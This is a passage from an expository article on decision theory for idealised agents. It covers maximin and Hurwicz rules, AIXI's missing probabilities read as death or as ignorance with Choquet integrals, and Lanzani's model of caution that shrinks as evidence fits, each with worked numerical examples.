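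The test is weaker as an argument for maximin, because every version of Hurwicz's rule passes. Learnability is therefore no reason to prefer pessimism to a mixture of pessimism and optimism. The test doesn't cover minimax regret or E-admissibility, at least in this form, because D depends only on the histories that one policy produces and can't compare them with what another policy would have achieved in the same environment. Kosoy leaves open whether any rules pass besides Hurwicz's and those that never penalise a larger set. If no others do, the test would be a new kind of justification for a family of rules that includes maximin, and every interesting member of that family uses a worst case for one particular reward function.

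### AIXI's missing probabilities

AIXI, the ideal Bayesian agent to which Matolcsi compared infra-Bayesianism, also has a form of ambiguity. It mixes the predictions of a very broad class of programs, some of which eventually stop producing predictions, and no algorithm can identify all of these in advance. The probabilities that AIXI assigns to the possible next observations can therefore sum to less than 1. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares two interpretations of the missing probability. The first treats it as the chance that the history ends, which the literature calls death. The second treats it as total ignorance about what comes next, so that AIXI's beliefs form a credal set containing every way of distributing the missing probability over possible continuations.

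For the second reading, Wyeth and Hutter value a policy with the Choquet integral, which extends expected values to probabilities that don't add up. For a non-negative reward f and defective probabilities ν, it is

the integral from 0 to ∞ of ν(f ≥ x) dx.

Suppose one outcome has probability 0.5 and a reward of 10, another has probability 0.3 and a reward of 2, and the remaining 0.2 is missing. The reward is certain to be at least 2 and is 10 with probability at least 0.5, so the Choquet integral is 2 + 0.5 × (10 − 2) = 6. Giving all the missing probability to the worse outcome yields the same value, 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2. In general, the Choquet integral equals the lowest expected reward over the credal set, so an agent that maximises it follows the maximin rule. If the missing probability instead meant death with no reward, the value would be 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 5.6.

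Wyeth and Hutter prove that the two readings agree with AIXI's usual value function when there are finitely many possible rewards, none is negative, and one is 0. The worst continuation then gives a reward of 0 forever, which has the same value as death. Under these conditions AIXI is a maximin agent, although Hutter didn't define it as one.

Their "perilous" environment shows why 0 has to be a possible reward. At each step t, which has weight 2^(−t), the agent chooses between two actions. Action 1 gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but has a 1/2 chance of ending the interaction before the agent receives it. Always choosing action 1 has value 1, and always choosing action 2 has value 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + …) = 2/3, so under the usual value function the agent should choose action 1.

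Here the only possible rewards are 1 and 2. Under the credal reading, the worst continuation after a missing prediction therefore gives a reward of 1 per step. Always choosing action 2 then has value 1 + 1/3 = 4/3, so the agent now prefers action 2. If 0 were added to the possible rewards, this value would fall back to 2/3 and the preference would reverse again, even if the environment never gave a reward of 0. The agent's choice thus depends on the range of its reward function as well as on the rewards it actually gets.

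Adding a constant c to every reward also has different effects:

| Policy | Death reading | Credal reading |
|---|---|---|
| Always action 1 | 1 + c | 1 + c |
| Always action 2 | (2 + c)/3 | 4/3 + c |

Under the death reading, action 2 becomes better when c is below −1/2, because the agent loses less by dying when its rewards are low. At c = −3, action 1 is worth −2 and action 2 is worth −1/3, even though each step of action 2 gives a reward of −1. Wyeth and Hutter cite earlier work on this suicidal behaviour in agents with negative rewards. Under the credal reading, every history goes on forever, so c adds the same amount to the value of both policies and doesn't affect the choice. This requires adding c to each entry in the list of possible rewards as well.

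The credal reading also has the advantage that, under suitable conditions, an algorithm can approximate its values from below. This isn't true in general of the death reading with negative rewards. But Wyeth and Hutter warn that treating the missing probability as ignorance doesn't by itself justify pessimism about it. An agent might instead rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to 1, and Wyeth and Hutter suggest looking for a principled way to do so.

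### Letting evidence set the degree of caution

Maximin and Hurwicz's rule fix the agent's caution in advance. Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, studies an agent that becomes less cautious as its models explain the data better. The agent has a prior over precise models and updates it by Bayes' rule, but it fears that none of them is right. It values an action a at the average, over its models q, of

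min over p of [the expected reward of a under p + D(p, q)/λ],

where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of p from q. Nature may choose any distribution p, but the penalty makes distributions far from q less damaging. If λ is close to 0, the agent is nearly Bayesian. If λ is very large, it plans for the worst outcome that its models regard as possible.

After t rounds, the agent computes λ from the data. It takes the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between its best-fitting model and the best-fitting distribution from a much broader class, then divides by t and by a constant c.

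In one of Lanzani's examples, an agent can bet 1 on heads, bet 1 on tails, or stay out. It considers only two models, one in which heads has probability 0.9 and one in which it has probability 0.4, while the true probability is 0.6. A Bayesian agent becomes almost certain of the 0.4 model, because it fits the data better, and bets on tails forever. The agent loses 0.2 per round on average, although staying out would cost nothing.

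For Lanzani's agent, the logarithm per round settles at about 0.081, so λ settles at about 0.081/c. Under the 0.4 model, the penalised value of betting on tails is positive only if λ is below about 0.405, so the agent stays out in the long run if c is below 0.2. It then avoids the losing bet but doesn't gain the missing model, so it never learns that betting on heads would earn 0.2 per round.

The Bayesian update and the measure of fit don't depend on the reward function, so two agents with different goals and the same data agree on both. The reward function affects the decision through the values of the actions and, less visibly, through c. If the stakes in the example were 10 instead of 1, the agent would stay out whenever λ was above 0.0405, so c would only have to be below 2. Under the plain maximin rule, multiplying every reward by 10 doesn't change the agent's choice.

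Lanzani proves that, for any given decision problem and margin, some c gives the agent a long-run average reward within that margin of what it could guarantee against every possible outcome, or higher. With the same c, the average is also within that margin of the best achievable if one of the models is nearly right. No single c works for every problem, so whoever sets it has to know the rewards at stake. The proof assumes that one model fits best whatever the agent does, and that models which agree about one action's results nearly agree about the others'. The second assumption excludes bandit problems, in which trying one arm reveals nothing about the rest.

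The rate at which evidence affects caution also matters. If an agent is wrong about the world and settles on an action, letting λ shrink relative to the average misfit makes it end up as a Bayesian who trusts the best-fitting model. An agent that lets λ grow relative to the misfit ends up applying maximin to every distribution its models don't rule out, and one that keeps λ proportional to the misfit stays in between. In an earlier version of the paper, Lanzani describes this as a smooth way to widen or narrow the set of models according to the evidence.

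The agent may also never settle on a policy. In Lanzani's application to monetary policy, a central bank's models fit the results of a conservative policy well, so the bank becomes less cautious and tries a more aggressive one. The models fit those results badly, so the bank becomes more cautious again and returns to the conservative policy. The agent's goals thus still influence how cautious it becomes, because they influence which data it sees.

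When Lanzani's rule is written as pairs, each distribution p has the constant b = D(p, q)/λ, which depends on the models and the data. For minimax regret the constant was −V*(μ), which depends on the reward function. Lanzani's rule therefore keeps the record of evidence independent of reward, but its agent makes the strong assumption that each action's results follow one fixed distribution. Under that assumption, a long period of good fit is a reason to be less cautious. If nature may change its choice at any time, as infra-Bayesian hypotheses allow, past fit gives no protection against what comes next.
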